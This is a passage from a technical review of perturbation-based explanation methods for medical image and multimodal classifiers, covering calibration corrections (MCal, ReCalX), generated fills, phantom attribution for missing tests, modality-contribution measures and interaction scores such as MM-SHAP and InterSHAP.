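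On brain MRI, Sridhar and colleagues also tested whether the correction improved the explanations. When they kept only the regions that LIME or SHAP ranked highest, the classifier lost less of its original confidence with MCal than without it. However, MCal's training already rewards keeping the original prediction on masked images, so some of this improvement would appear even if the ranking stayed the same. In selected examples, LIME also gave less weight with MCal to patches at the border of the scan, where tumors are less likely, but this only shows that the explanations agree with medical expectations.

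### Correcting the confidence: ReCalX

Masking an image can also make a classifier too confident or not confident enough without changing the label it predicts. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For instance, about 80% of the images to which it gives a 0.8 probability of "tumor" should show a tumor. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) shows how calibration errors affect the measured importance of a set of regions across a dataset.

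They start from the cross-entropy loss, −ln(probability given to the correct class), which is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. The predictive power of a set of regions is the average loss with everything hidden minus the average loss with that set visible. It splits into three parts:

predictive power = baseline bias + information − calibration error

The baseline bias is the divergence between the true class frequencies and the classifier's output for a fully hidden image. The information term is how much the classifier's outputs reveal about the true class when the chosen regions are visible. The calibration error is the average divergence between the true class frequencies among images that receive the same output and that output.

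Suppose half of all scans show a tumor, but the classifier gives a black image a "tumor" probability of 0.1. The baseline bias is 0.511. With region A visible, the classifier gives "tumor" a probability of 0.99 for half the scans and 0.01 for the other half, but the class it favors is correct only 80% of the time in both groups. The information is 0.193 and the calibration error is 0.429. The predictive power is 0.511 + 0.193 − 0.429 = 0.275, which overstates the information in A by more than 40%. When a user compares two sets of regions, the baseline bias cancels because it is the same for both, but the calibration errors usually differ.

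The ReCalX correction uses temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by the same positive number, the temperature, and so never changes the order of the classes. A temperature of 2 turns logits of 6, 1, 0 and 0 into 3, 0.5, 0 and 0, which lowers the leading class's probability from 0.99 to 0.85. ReCalX divides the range from 0% to 100% of the image hidden into bins, usually ten, and fits a separate temperature for each one. The ImageNet experiments used 200 validation images with 10 masks each per bin.

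The table shows the largest calibration error across all the fractions of the image that were hidden. Zero fill sets the hidden region's input values to zero, which is black on the usual pixel scale but the mean colour if the program subtracts the mean first. DenseNet121 is a convolutional network, and SigLIP is a model trained to match images with text.

| Network | Fill | Uncorrected | One temperature, fitted on intact images | ReCalX |
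|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | zero | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | zero | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | zero | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | zero | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| ResNet50 | blur | 0.416 | 0.166 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet121 | blur | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| ViT | blur | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| SigLIP | blur | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.010 |

Replacing hidden regions with blur instead of zeros caused much smaller errors for three of the networks but made almost no difference for ResNet50. A single temperature fitted on intact images made the ViT's errors worse. For most of the networks, the error grew as more of the image was hidden, but with the zero fill, ResNet50 had its largest errors when little was hidden. Hiding only one region at a time, as occlusion does, therefore doesn't always cause smaller errors than hiding several.

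ReCalX also made the explanations more stable. Decker and colleagues made tiny changes to 200 ImageNet photographs and measured how much the attributions changed. With the zero fill, the average change for the ViT fell from 1.50 to 1.16 with LIME, and from 1.04 to 0.88 with the method that hides one region at a time. Stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a method that always returned the same map would be perfectly stable.

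An earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), compared ImageNet explanations with people's judgements of which areas mattered. For DenseNet, the rank correlation rose from 0.164 to 0.240 with Shapley values and from 0.193 to 0.210 with LIME. These correlations are modest and measure agreement with people, not with the classifier. A more direct test removed the highest-ranked features and retrained the models, and performance fell more when ReCalX had ranked the features. But that test used only tabular data, so it doesn't show that the image attributions became more faithful.

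### A bound that is too loose to help

Both papers also state a theorem about single explanations. It compares the actual attribution with the one that a perfectly calibrated version of the classifier would give. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average squared difference per region ≤ 2 × (largest calibration error) + √(8 × ln(1/δ))

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the last term is √(8 × 3.00) = 4.9. But Shapley values computed from probabilities always lie between −1 and 1, so two of them differ by at most 2 and their squared difference is at most 4. The bound therefore holds for every classifier, however badly calibrated. Even with zero calibration error, it falls below 4 only at confidence levels below about 86%.

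If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, the two attributions are identical by definition, yet the bound still allows a difference of up to 4.9. As printed, the theorem provides no evidence that better calibration improves an individual explanation, so the case for ReCalX on single images depends on the experiments.

### Explaining the corrected classifier or the deployed one

One objection to both corrections is that the user ends up explaining a different classifier from the one in use. The objection is weaker for ReCalX because it doesn't change how the classifier ranks the classes for any image, masked or intact. Because the ranking stays the same, ReCalX also can't reduce missingness bias as Sridhar and colleagues measure it. If the classifier labels a masked scan "healthy" when a tumor is still visible, ReCalX can change the classifier's confidence in that label but not the label itself.

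ReCalX can still change the attributions, since these depend on probabilities. Two masked images with identical logits get different probabilities if the fractions of the image hidden fall into different bins. On a 49-region grid, four hidden regions cover 8% of the image and five cover 10.2%. These fractions fall into different bins, so hiding the fifth region can change the score even if it doesn't affect the logits.

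MCal can change the predicted label, which it must be able to do to correct a drift towards one class. In Sridhar and colleagues' tests, it did not reduce accuracy, even on clean images, but individual images may still change label. Before using an explanation from a corrected classifier, a user should check that it gives the intact image the same label as the deployed classifier does. If the labels differ, the explanation is for a prediction that the deployed classifier did not make.

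MCal's training target also changes the meaning of the score, which after correction estimates how likely the classifier is to choose a class for the intact image, given its output for the masked one. This is useful for finding the evidence behind a label, but less so for predicting how the deployed classifier will respond to scans with dark artefacts or blacked-out patient details. If such scans push the classifier towards "healthy", the correction could hide a real fault. Comparing attributions before and after the correction would show how much of the result comes from the fill.

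### Generated fills

Generated fills leave the classifier alone and try to make the masked images more realistic. Sridhar and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and Nguyen that removes regions with generative models. In occlusion or LIME, an image generator receives the visible part of the picture and paints plausible content into the hidden part. The program then runs the classifier on the completed image. Averaging over several completions makes the result depend less on any single one:

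effect of hiding a region = score of the intact image − average score over the generated completions

Completing the image addresses both errors described earlier. The completed image has no black squares that could suggest a crossword puzzle, and a uniform region can be filled with content that differs from the original. But Sridhar and colleagues caution that such methods are often complex and can introduce artefacts.

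The attribution also depends on what the generator learned. Suppose a classifier gives a scan a "tumor" score of 0.9 when the tumor is visible and 0.1 when healthy tissue replaces it. A generator trained only on healthy brains always fills the gap with healthy tissue, so hiding the tumor has an effect of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A generator trained on patients' scans might respond to signs of swelling around the gap by filling in a tumor in 60% of its completions. The average score is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so the effect is 0.9 − 0.58 = 0.32 for the same scan and classifier.

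The two values measure different things, so neither is wrong. The first shows how the classifier responds to healthy tissue in place of the tumor. The second shows how much the tumor region adds to what the generator can infer from the area around it. The rose hips in Lindl and colleagues' photograph seemed unimportant because the generator could infer the fruit from the remaining rims.

LIME depends more on the generator than occlusion does, because the generator must fill in about half the image for each mask instead of one small region. With five completions per mask, LIME's 1,000 masks require 5,000 runs each of the generator and the classifier, while occlusion on a 7 by 7 grid requires 245 of each, plus one classifier run on the intact image. Looking at some of the completed images can reveal obvious mistakes, such as a redrawn object, but in a medical scan, realistic content can still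 be wrong for that patient.

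## Explaining a prediction from an image and a patient record

Some medical classifiers take two kinds of input, called modalities: an image and the patient's record. A photograph of the retina can show the damage of diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can lead to blindness, and the record adds facts that are hard to see in the photograph. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *A panoramic perspective*, note that patients who have had diabetes for longer tend to have more severe retinopathy, and that insulin use gives information about their treatment. A doctor who sees the classifier's prediction may want to know whether it was based on the photograph, the record or both.

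### How the two inputs come together

Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, built a typical classifier of this kind. It sorts people into three groups: cognitively normal, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease. It works as follows:

1. The image branch, a convolutional network, turns a three-dimensional MRI scan into a list of 128 numbers.
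2. The record branch, a much smaller network, turns seven fields, including age, education and the result of a short cognitive test, into a list of 64 numbers.
3. The fusion step joins the two lists into one list of 192 numbers.
4. The final layers turn this list into a logit for each group.

*Multimodal Explainability via Latent Shift applied to COVID-19 stratification* (Guarrasi, Tronchin and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of design intermediate fusion, because the inputs are combined partway through a network whose parts are all trained together. In early fusion, a single model receives the raw data or extracted features from both inputs. In late fusion, a separate model makes a prediction from each input, and a rule such as averaging combines the predictions. Usage varies, and Brima and colleagues describe their own design as late fusion.

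Brima and colleagues also tried a fusion step called cross-attention, which they describe as re-weighting the record's information for each patient according to the image. The printed formula does not do this, because attention divides a total weight of 1 among the available items. The record is a single item here, so its weight is always 1. The two inputs can still affect each other in later layers. A description of the fusion step is therefore a poor guide to how the trained network uses its inputs, and a user has to change the inputs to find out.

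### One mask for patches and fields

Local surrogate and perturbation-based methods can both handle an image combined with a patient record by giving each record field its own entry in the mask. Occlusion hides each image patch in turn, then each field. For a photograph with 240 patches and a record with seven fields, this takes 247 runs of the classifier, plus one on the intact input. Occlusion measures the change in the same score each time, so a user can compare a patch directly with a field.

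LIME and KernelSHAP sample masks that each cover both the superpixels and the record fields, then fit one linear model to the results. With 100 superpixels and seven fields, each mask has 107 entries. The kernel treats hiding any one of them as the same distance from the original, even though a superpixel covers about 1% of the photograph and a field may hold the most important fact in the patient's history.

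LIME's default kernel gives a weight of 0.99 to the mask that hides the whole record and shows the whole photograph, the same weight it gives a mask that hides seven background superpixels. It gives a weight of 0.01 to the mask that hides the whole photograph and shows the whole record. KernelSHAP gives the record and photograph masks equal weight, because its kernel weights masks that hide seven entries the same as masks that show only seven. But there are about 26 billion masks of each size, so a random sample will almost certainly include neither of the two.

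The fills can also change the two kinds of input by different amounts. Replacing a superpixel with its mean colour may hardly change it, while filling in a field in the patient record can turn a "yes" into a "no". A large coefficient for a field may partly reflect this larger change.

A field's LIME coefficient also describes the effect of that field when about half the photograph is hidden. Suppose a classifier ignores the record when the photograph is clear and relies on it otherwise. For a patient with a clear photograph, occluding a field leaves the photograph intact, so every field gets a value near zero, while LIME may rank the fields highest. Occlusion describes the actual prediction better in this case.

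Shapley values depend on how many superpixels the image is divided into. Suppose the score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 only if the classifier receives both a lesion in the photograph and the field "insulin use: yes". If the lesion lies in one superpixel, the lesion and the field each get 0.4. If the lesion spans three superpixels and the classifier needs all of them, the field and each superpixel get 0.2 apiece. The photograph's total is then 0.6 and the record's is 0.2, although the classifier has not changed.

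Treating each modality as a single region avoids this. With only two regions, the Shapley value needs four runs of the classifier:

image's value = ½ × [(score with image only − score with neither) + (score with both − score with record only)]

In the example, this gives ½ × [(0.1 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.1)] = 0.4 however many superpixels the lesion covers. The result no longer shows which part of the photograph matters, so a map requires a separate calculation. As with the OR and AND classifiers, the value doesn't show whether either input alone is enough or both are necessary.

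### Filling in a hidden field

A program that hides a field in a patient record must replace it with another value, just as it must fill in a hidden image patch, but fields depend on each other more strictly than patches do. Suppose a record contains "diabetes: yes", "years since diagnosis: 10" and "insulin use: yes". If the program hides the first field by changing it to "no", the record describes someone without diabetes who was diagnosed with it ten years ago and takes insulin. No such patient exists in accurate training data, so the classifier's response may be weak evidence of how it uses the field for real patients.

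| Fill for "diabetes: yes" | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| the opposite value | no | contradicts the other two fields |
| the average over all patients | for example 0.2, if 1 stands for yes | no patient has this value |
| zeros in separate "yes" and "no" columns | neither yes nor no | new to the classifier unless its training included it |
| the value from another patient | yes or no | may contradict the other two fields |
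| all three diabetes fields from another patient | a consistent set | may contradict the photograph |

Hiding one field at a time can give misleading values even when the fill avoids contradictions. With only "diabetes" hidden, insulin use and ten years since diagnosis still reveal the disease, so the score may barely change. Each of the three fields could then get a value near zero even if the classifier relies heavily on the patient having diabetes.

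Hiding the three fields together solves this, just as a superpixel groups pixels with similar information. Copying all three from another patient keeps them consistent with each other, and averaging over several patients makes the result depend less on the choice of patient. The new values can still conflict with the photograph, for example if it shows advanced retinopathy and the copied fields describe someone without diabetes. Changing the field for the examined eye also creates a mismatch, because a retinal photograph usually reveals whether it shows a left or a right eye.

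Hiding words in a written report causes a similar problem. Removing "no" from "no acute disease" reverses the meaning instead of removing information.

### Credit for a test the patient never had

Some fields are empty before any explanation begins, because the patient did not have the test. The classifier still needs a value, so a program fills one in, and an attribution method may then give credit to that value. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, calls this phantom attribution and measures it as a share:

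phantom share = sum of the absolute attributions of missing modalities / sum of all absolute attributions

Kamalov used a model that predicts whether people with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within three years, and data from 307 people with the impairment. The model takes six groups of inputs, including MRI measurements, results from brain scans for amyloid protein, and cognitive tests. Everyone had complete data, so Kamalov could remove every combination of four costly input groups and later restore the true values.

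Across five ways of handling missing data, the missing modalities received 12–23% of the total attribution. When all four modalities were missing, their share rose to 28–45%. Giving the model an indicator of which values were missing produced the smallest share, but no method reduced it to zero.

The amount also depended on the reference values that the attribution method used. Suppose a program replaces a missing test result with the average. If the attribution method also hides fields by replacing them with the average, hiding the missing result changes nothing, and its attribution is zero. If the method replaces hidden fields with zeros instead, the score may change, and part of it is then attributed to a test that never took place. Using the same fixed value to fill in missing results and to hide fields avoids this case.

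A filled-in value can still improve predictions because it carries information about the average patient. Phantom attribution is therefore a fault in the explanation and doesn't show that the prediction is wrong.

Restoring the true values also let Kamalov check whether a missing test would change the prediction, which matters to doctors. Language models that turned the attributions into written reports answered this question correctly in only 27% to 41% of cases. When a program checked their claims against the prediction model and had the wrong ones corrected, accuracy rose to 69% for freely downloadable language models and 99.9% for a proprietary one.

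### Measuring how much each modality contributes

To compare an image with a record across a whole dataset, Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are you looking at?*, extended occlusion to a measure they call modality contribution. For each patient, the program hides one part of the input at a time and compares the outputs:

change from one part = sum over all outputs of |output for the intact input − output with the part hidden|

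It adds up the changes for all the parts of each modality, averages these totals over the patients, and divides:

image's contribution = image total / (image total + record total)

The contributions add up to 1, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The method needs only black-box access and no correct labels. Gapp and colleagues fill hidden image patches with the image's mean pixel value and hidden numerical fields with the mean over the dataset. For yes-or-no fields, they recommend using two columns that are both set to zero when the field is hidden.

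They tested the measure on three medical datasets:

- **Chest X-rays with written reports.** The 3,677 pairs have 14 classes: 12 diseases, support devices such as catheters, and "no finding". Gapp and colleagues removed the class names from the reports.
- **Retinal photographs with records (BRSET).** The 16,266 photographs come from 8,524 patients, and also have 14 classes. The seven record fields are age, other illnesses, years with diabetes, insulin use, sex, examined eye and diabetes diagnosis.
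- **Head and neck CT with records (Hecktor 22).** The image input is the outline of the tumor in the CT scan, and the record has nine fields. The networks predict the time until relapse for 444 patients instead of choosing a class.

Each combined network uses a ResNet or a vision transformer (ViT) for the image and a small fully connected network (MLP) or the language model LLaMA II for the other input. The table shows the contributions, along with the performance of each combined network and of separate networks trained on one modality. For X-rays and retinal photographs, performance is the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random patient with a disease above one without it, averaged over the classes. For CT, it is the c-index, a similar measure of how well a network orders patients by time to relapse. On both measures, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

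| Data and network | Image : record or report | Combined | Image alone | Record or report alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, ResNet + MLP | 0.59 : 0.41 | 0.892 | 0.677 | 0.921 |
| X-ray, ResNet + LLaMA II | 0.18 : 0.82 | 0.927 | 0.677 | 0.941 |
| X-ray, ViT + LLaMA II | 0.13 : 0.87 | 0.966 | 0.629 | 0.941 |
| X-ray, ViT + MLP | 0.02 : 0.98 | 0.904 | 0.629 | 0.921 |
| Retina, ResNet + MLP | 0.92 : 0.08 | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.669 |
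| Retina, ViT + MLP | 0.67 : 0.33 | 0.798 | 0.724 | 0.669 |
| CT, ResNet + MLP | 0.65 : 0.35 | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.572 |
| CT, ViT + MLP | 0.00 : 1.00 | 0.605 | 0.678 | 0.572 |

Gapp and colleagues observe that the modality that contributes more also tends to predict better alone. This holds in six of the eight rows. In the first row, the X-ray contributes more than the report although it predicts far worse alone. In the last row, the network gives no weight to the tumor outline, although the outline predicts better alone than the record does.

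These exceptions are consistent with the measure, because a network can rely on the weaker input. The last row fits this explanation. If the network ignores the outline, it should perform about as well as one given only the record, and its 0.605 is closer to the record's 0.572 than to the image's 0.678. Gapp and colleagues call such cases unimodal collapse. Adding a modality often did not help, as only three of the eight combined networks outperformed the best single-input network.

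Performance also doesn't measure how much a model relies on each modality. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) point out in *MM-SHAP* that a model may use relevant information from a modality and still give a wrong answer, which an accuracy test would miss. They therefore propose a score for image-and-text models that uses Shapley values to calculate the share each modality contributes to a prediction.

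### What the total includes

Because the measure adds up changes for all classes, it doesn't explain why the network predicted a particular class. In one example, the network correctly chose "support devices" for an X-ray of a patient with a catheter. The word "catheter" in the report had the largest effect on that class, but the smallest average effect over all classes. The words "no" and "acute" had the largest average effects, perhaps because the report ends with "no acute disease" and hiding one of these words changes the predictions for many diseases at once. Likewise, the image patch with the largest effect on "support devices" had the smallest average effect. A doctor who wants to know why the network detected a device needs the values for that class alone.

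The measure also uses absolute changes, so small random effects add up instead of cancelling. Suppose none of the 240 patches in a photograph matters, but hiding each one shifts the output up or down by 0.002. The image total is then 0.48. If the seven fields total 0.12, the image's contribution is 0.8.

Gapp and colleagues divided each retinal photograph into 240 patches and used seven fields from the patient record. For the ResNet, the average field changed the output about three times as much as the average patch, but there were 34 times as many patches as fields. Most of the image's 92% share may still reflect real use of the photograph, since the image network alone performed far better than the record network. The exact share depends on how finely the program divides each input.

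The ranking of record fields also needs careful reading. For the ResNet, age accounts for 29% of the record's contribution, while diabetes diagnosis, years with diabetes and insulin use account for 16%, 13% and 11%. The three diabetes fields add up to 40%, but the program hid them one at a time, so the sum doesn't measure the effect of hiding them all together. The field recording which eye was examined accounts for 9%, which is surprising because it contains little information about disease. Sensitivity to the value that replaces a hidden field could explain part of this.

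### Testing the effect of patch size

An invented example shows how much the division into patches can matter. Hiding the whole image lowers the score by 0.8, and hiding the record, treated as a single part, lowers it by 0.4. The program splits the image into halves and hides each separately.

| How the classifier uses the halves | Effect of hiding each half | Image total | Image's contribution |
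|---|---|---|---|
| either half is enough | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| their effects add up | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| it needs both halves | 0.8 and 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.80 |

If the program hides the whole image at once, the total is 0.8 and the contribution is 0.67 in every row. The measure can therefore be zero for an image that changes the score more than the record does. Likewise, the 0.00 for the CT network does not prove that the network ignores the tumor outline, because the program hid one eighth of the image volume at a time. Hiding the whole volume at once would show whether it does.

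In the main text, Gapp and colleagues write that larger patches do not substantially change the estimated contribution, as long as each patch is large enough to hide significant information. They also list the choice of patch size as a limitation. In an appendix, they tested 36 combinations of image patches and text parts on the X-ray network with a ResNet and an MLP. The main results for this network, with 196 patches and single words, are 0.59 : 0.41. With 16 patches and 16 text parts, the appendix reports 0.24 : 0.76, which reverses which modality contributes more. Both the image and the text are divided differently in this comparison, so the image patches may not account for the whole shift, but the shift is hard to reconcile with the claim that patch size has little effect.

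The appendix recommends 16 parts for each modality as a balanced choice, because fine divisions, it states, tend to overestimate the image's contribution and coarse ones the text's. But the experiment has no known correct answer, so it can't show which ratio is an overestimate. The appendix also gives a general rule: take the largest number of parts that the least divisible modality allows, and divide every modality into half that many. For a record with seven fields, this means three or four parts for each modality, far fewer than the 240 patches used for the retinal results.

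A better check would use a classifier with a known answer. For example, a researcher could train one model on images and another on records, and combine their scores as

score = *w* × image score + (1 − *w*) × record score

With *w* = 0, the image's contribution must be zero for every patch size, and it should rise as *w* increases. For an ordinary network, where the true contribution is unknown, a user can repeat the calculation at several patch sizes and report the range. Hiding each modality completely takes only two more runs per patient and does not depend on patch size. However, a completely filled image is very unlike the training data, and if the record contains the same evidence as the image, hiding either one may barely change the prediction. The measure does not model such interactions between modalities. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025) set out to quantify them in *Measuring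 Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*.

Some methods measure how much a model relies on each modality without dividing the input into patches. Guarrasi and colleagues built a network that compresses a chest X-ray and a patient record into a list of numbers each and can reconstruct both inputs from these lists. Their method shifts the lists to simulate a different prediction and measures each modality's importance by how much its list changes. This requires a network designed for the purpose, so it can't explain an existing black box. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) presents *counterfactual modality attribution*, which also aims to identify the modality behind a prediction, particularly when the model relies on a shortcut.

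### Explaining each modality separately

Many studies explain the image and the record with different methods. Brima and colleagues used Grad-CAM++ to make heatmaps of the MRI scans and calculated SHAP values for the record fields. Grad-CAM++ uses gradients and the activations of the image branch's last convolutional layer. The heatmaps are normalised, so the warmest colour marks the strongest area in the scan even if the scan barely affects the prediction. The SHAP values reach about 7 for Alzheimer's disease, which is possible for a logit but not for a probability. The heatmaps and SHAP values have no common unit, so a doctor can't tell from them whether the scan or the record mattered more.

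The input that predicted better on its own differed between the two datasets. In the development data, the record alone had an AUC of 0.879 for the three groups, compared with 0.764 for the scan alone and 0.855 for the better combined network. In a second collection of patients, the scan alone had an AUC of 0.910, compared with 0.798 for the record alone and 0.909 for the better combined network. The combined networks may have relied on the two inputs to different degrees, but separate explanations of the scan and the record can't measure this.

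For the record fields, SHAP and the gradient-based method integrated gradients gave very similar overall rankings, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.96 in the two datasets. The short cognitive test ranked first in both. Brima and colleagues caution that this test is closely related to the diagnosis itself, so its importance may not provide new information about the disease. They recommend applying integrated gradients to both the image and the record, which would make the attributions easier to compare. Occluding image patches and record fields would also put both inputs on a common scale, without requiring access to gradients.

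In *Explainable AI-Driven Analysis of Radiology Reports Using Text and Image Data*, Zamir, Khan and colleagues (2025) trained separate models for text and images. A language model, LLaMA-3.1, classified chest X-ray reports as normal or abnormal with 98% accuracy, and the best image networks classified the X-rays with 84% accuracy. LIME and SHAP highlighted words such as "opacity" and "consolidation" in the reports, and LIME produced heatmaps for the images.

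Zamir and colleagues argue that separate analysis lets doctors check each modality independently, which is reasonable if a hospital uses the models separately. But separate analysis can't explain a combined decision, because there is no combined model. If the language model predicts "abnormal" from the report and the image network predicts "normal", neither explanation shows which prediction should count. The models' accuracies are also hard to compare, because a report already contains a radiologist's interpretation of the image, which makes the language model's task easier.

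Hamza-Cherif and Settouti (2026), in *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening*, built models that combine interview transcripts, voice recordings and "imaging" to predict depression in 180 people. "Imaging" here means average facial positions and gaze directions from video. Their final ensemble, one of their two best models, is a late-fusion model that averages a probability from each modality. They used SHAP and LIME on a different combined model. They applied SHAP to XGBoost, a model made of decision trees that receives all the features at once.

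For XGBoost, text received 51.0% of the total attribution, audio 43.5% and imaging 5.5%. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti studied the final ensemble by shuffling each modality's probabilities among the participants and measuring how much performance fell. The AUC fell by 0.023 for imaging, 0.021 for text and 0.013 for audio. Imaging thus had the smallest share of the XGBoost attribution but the largest effect on the ensemble's AUC. Measured by macro-F1 instead, text had the largest effect and imaging the smallest.

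Hamza-Cherif and Settouti warn against using the SHAP values to explain the ensemble, since the two analyses concern different models and define importance differently. Shuffling also measures performance over a group, so it doesn't explain one person's prediction. But an average of three probabilities is easy to explain directly:

contribution of a modality = (its probability − its probability for the filled input) / 3

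Suppose the text, imaging and audio models give one person probabilities of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.60, and these fall to 0.30, 0.45 and 0.45 when the inputs are replaced with the fill. The contributions are then about 0.17, 0.02 and 0.05. They add up to the difference between the ensemble's two scores, 0.40 with the fill and 0.63 with the real inputs, and are also the Shapley values of the three modalities. The contributions still depend on the fill, but calculating them doesn't require a surrogate model. In this study, the ensemble's average AUC in cross-validation was only 0.558, so we would learn little about depression even from an exact account of its predictions.

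## Measuring whether image and record overlap or interact

A network given only a scan may learn to infer facts from it that a patient record would contain. Herzog, Brändli and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in mulimodal deep transformation models for stroke outcome prediction*, found a likely case. They trained networks to predict whether patients would be independent three months after a stroke or a transient ischemic attack, a brief episode with similar symptoms. Each of the 407 patients had a diffusion-weighted MRI scan, on which stroke damage appears bright, and a record that included age, earlier illnesses and the severity of symptoms on admission.

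One model used only the scan, one only the record, and one both. Herzog and colleagues applied occlusion and Grad-CAM to the two models that used scans. When the scan-only model predicted a poor outcome, the average maps highlighted parts of the frontal lobes. These areas are associated with age, which strongly predicts recovery. The maps for the model that also received the record no longer highlighted these areas. Herzog and colleagues conclude that the scan-only model had picked up signs of age, which became redundant once the record supplied the patient's age.

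The models' performance supports this explanation. The AUC was 0.714 for the scan alone, 0.809 for the record alone and 0.812 for both, so the scan added almost nothing to the record. However, the combined model received all the fields at once, so a field other than age may have made the frontal regions redundant. Training one model with age as the only field, and another with every field except age, would help settle this.

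The map from the combined model doesn't show that the frontal lobes contain no information about recovery. It shows that this network makes little use of them when it also has the record. Hiding the age field would not bring them back either, because of how the model combines its inputs:

log-odds of a good outcome = a number computed from the scan + a weighted sum of the record fields

The network computes the first number from the scan alone, so changing the age field can't affect it. A researcher has to train a second model without the age field to find out whether the scan could replace it.

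### Overlap in the data, interaction in the classifier

*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) uses information theory to separate several ways in which two inputs can help predict an outcome. Redundant information is available from either input, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from the two together. If the record only repeats what the scan shows, all the information is redundant. Under a rule called XOR, the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is "yes". Neither input helps predict that outcome alone, so all the information is synergistic.

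Overlap, or redundant information, is a property of the data. Interaction is a property of the classifier, and measuring it takes four scores:

interaction = score with both − score with image only − score with record only + score with neither

The result is zero if the image changes the score by the same amount with and without the record. An invented example shows why overlap and interaction need separate measurements. Suppose the scan and the record each contain the same yes-or-no fact, and they always agree. For a patient with "yes" in both, three classifiers give these scores, with "no" as the fill:

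| Rule | Neither | Image only | Record only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| average of the two | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The three classifiers make identical predictions for every real patient and differ only on masked inputs. In all three cases, the image and the record overlap completely in the data, so an interaction of zero is not evidence that they contain different information.

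### The term a linear surrogate leaves out

With the whole image as one region and the whole record as another, a linear surrogate has three numbers to fit to four scores: a constant and two coefficients. It can match all four only if the interaction is zero. Adding a product term solves this:

predicted score = constant + *a* × image + *b* × record + *c* × image × record

Here "image" and "record" are 1 if shown and 0 if hidden, so their product is 1 only when both are shown. If the fit matches all four scores exactly, *c* equals the interaction. Without the product term, KernelSHAP adds half of *c* to each of the other two coefficients.

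For example, suppose the score is 0 with neither input, 0.4 with the image only, 0.6 with the record only and 1.05 with both. The calculation is:

- interaction: 1.05 − 0.4 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.05
- image's Shapley value: ½ × [(0.4 − 0) + (1.05 − 0.6)] = 0.425
- record's Shapley value: ½ × [(0.6 − 0) + (1.05 − 0.4)] = 0.625

Each Shapley value includes half of the interaction, or 0.025. Subtracting that half from each leaves main effects of 0.40 for the image and 0.60 for the record. The main effects and the interaction add up to 1.05, as do the two Shapley values alone.

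Maps that give one number per patch also lack an interaction term. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of popular attribution maps for models that match images with text in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*. A surrogate could include a product term for every patch-field pair, but a photograph with 240 patches and a record with seven fields would require 1,680 extra coefficients and many more masks to estimate them.

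### From Shapley values to an interaction share

MM-SHAP, the score that Parcalabescu and Frank proposed for models that process images and text, adds up the sizes of the Shapley values in each modality:

text share = sum of |Shapley value| over the words / sum of |Shapley value| over the words and patches

When the text is longer, the method splits the image into more, smaller patches so that both modalities have a similar number of parts. Of six models tested, CLIP used text and image about equally, LXMERT relied more on the image, and four versions of ALBEF relied more on the text. Earlier studies had measured how much accuracy fell when one modality was missing or wrong, and they disagreed about which modality such models favour.

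Parcalabescu and Frank show how accuracy can mislead when a model checks whether a caption fits a photograph. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a photograph of a dog will also reject it for a blank photograph. Its accuracy stays the same even if it used the photograph of the dog to reject the caption.

MM-SHAP avoids this problem, but it doesn't separate interactions from main effects. The OR classifier, for which either of two regions is enough, and the AND classifier, which needs both, had identical Shapley values. If one region were a patch and the other a word, the text share would be 50% for both classifiers.

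InterSHAP, the method of Wenderoth and colleagues, reports the interaction separately. For one patient and two modalities, it is

InterSHAP = |interaction| / (|image's main effect| + |record's main effect| + |interaction|)

In the example with scores of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.05, this is 0.05 / 1.05, or 4.8%. The calculation takes four runs of the classifier, however many patches the image has. Three modalities take eight runs, and each further modality doubles the number.

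Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on neural networks trained on artificial data. The share attributed to interaction between modalities was 0.2% when one modality held all the information and 98.0% when the task required both. It was 38.6% when the modalities held the same information, a case with no correct value because a network can combine duplicate information with or without interaction.

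They also applied it to intensive-care data, which combined hourly measurements with fixed facts such as age. For two networks, the shares were 11.0% and 12.3% when predicting mortality, but 1.2% and 6.8% when predicting whether a diagnosis belonged to a certain group. So how much a network combines its inputs depends on the task as well as its design.

### Tissue slides and gene activity in glioma

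Researchers often attribute the benefit of combining modalities to interactions between them. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, using data from 575 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumor. The inputs were microscope images of tumor tissue and RNA data measuring the activity of 12,778 genes. A separate network turned each input into a list of 2,048 numbers.

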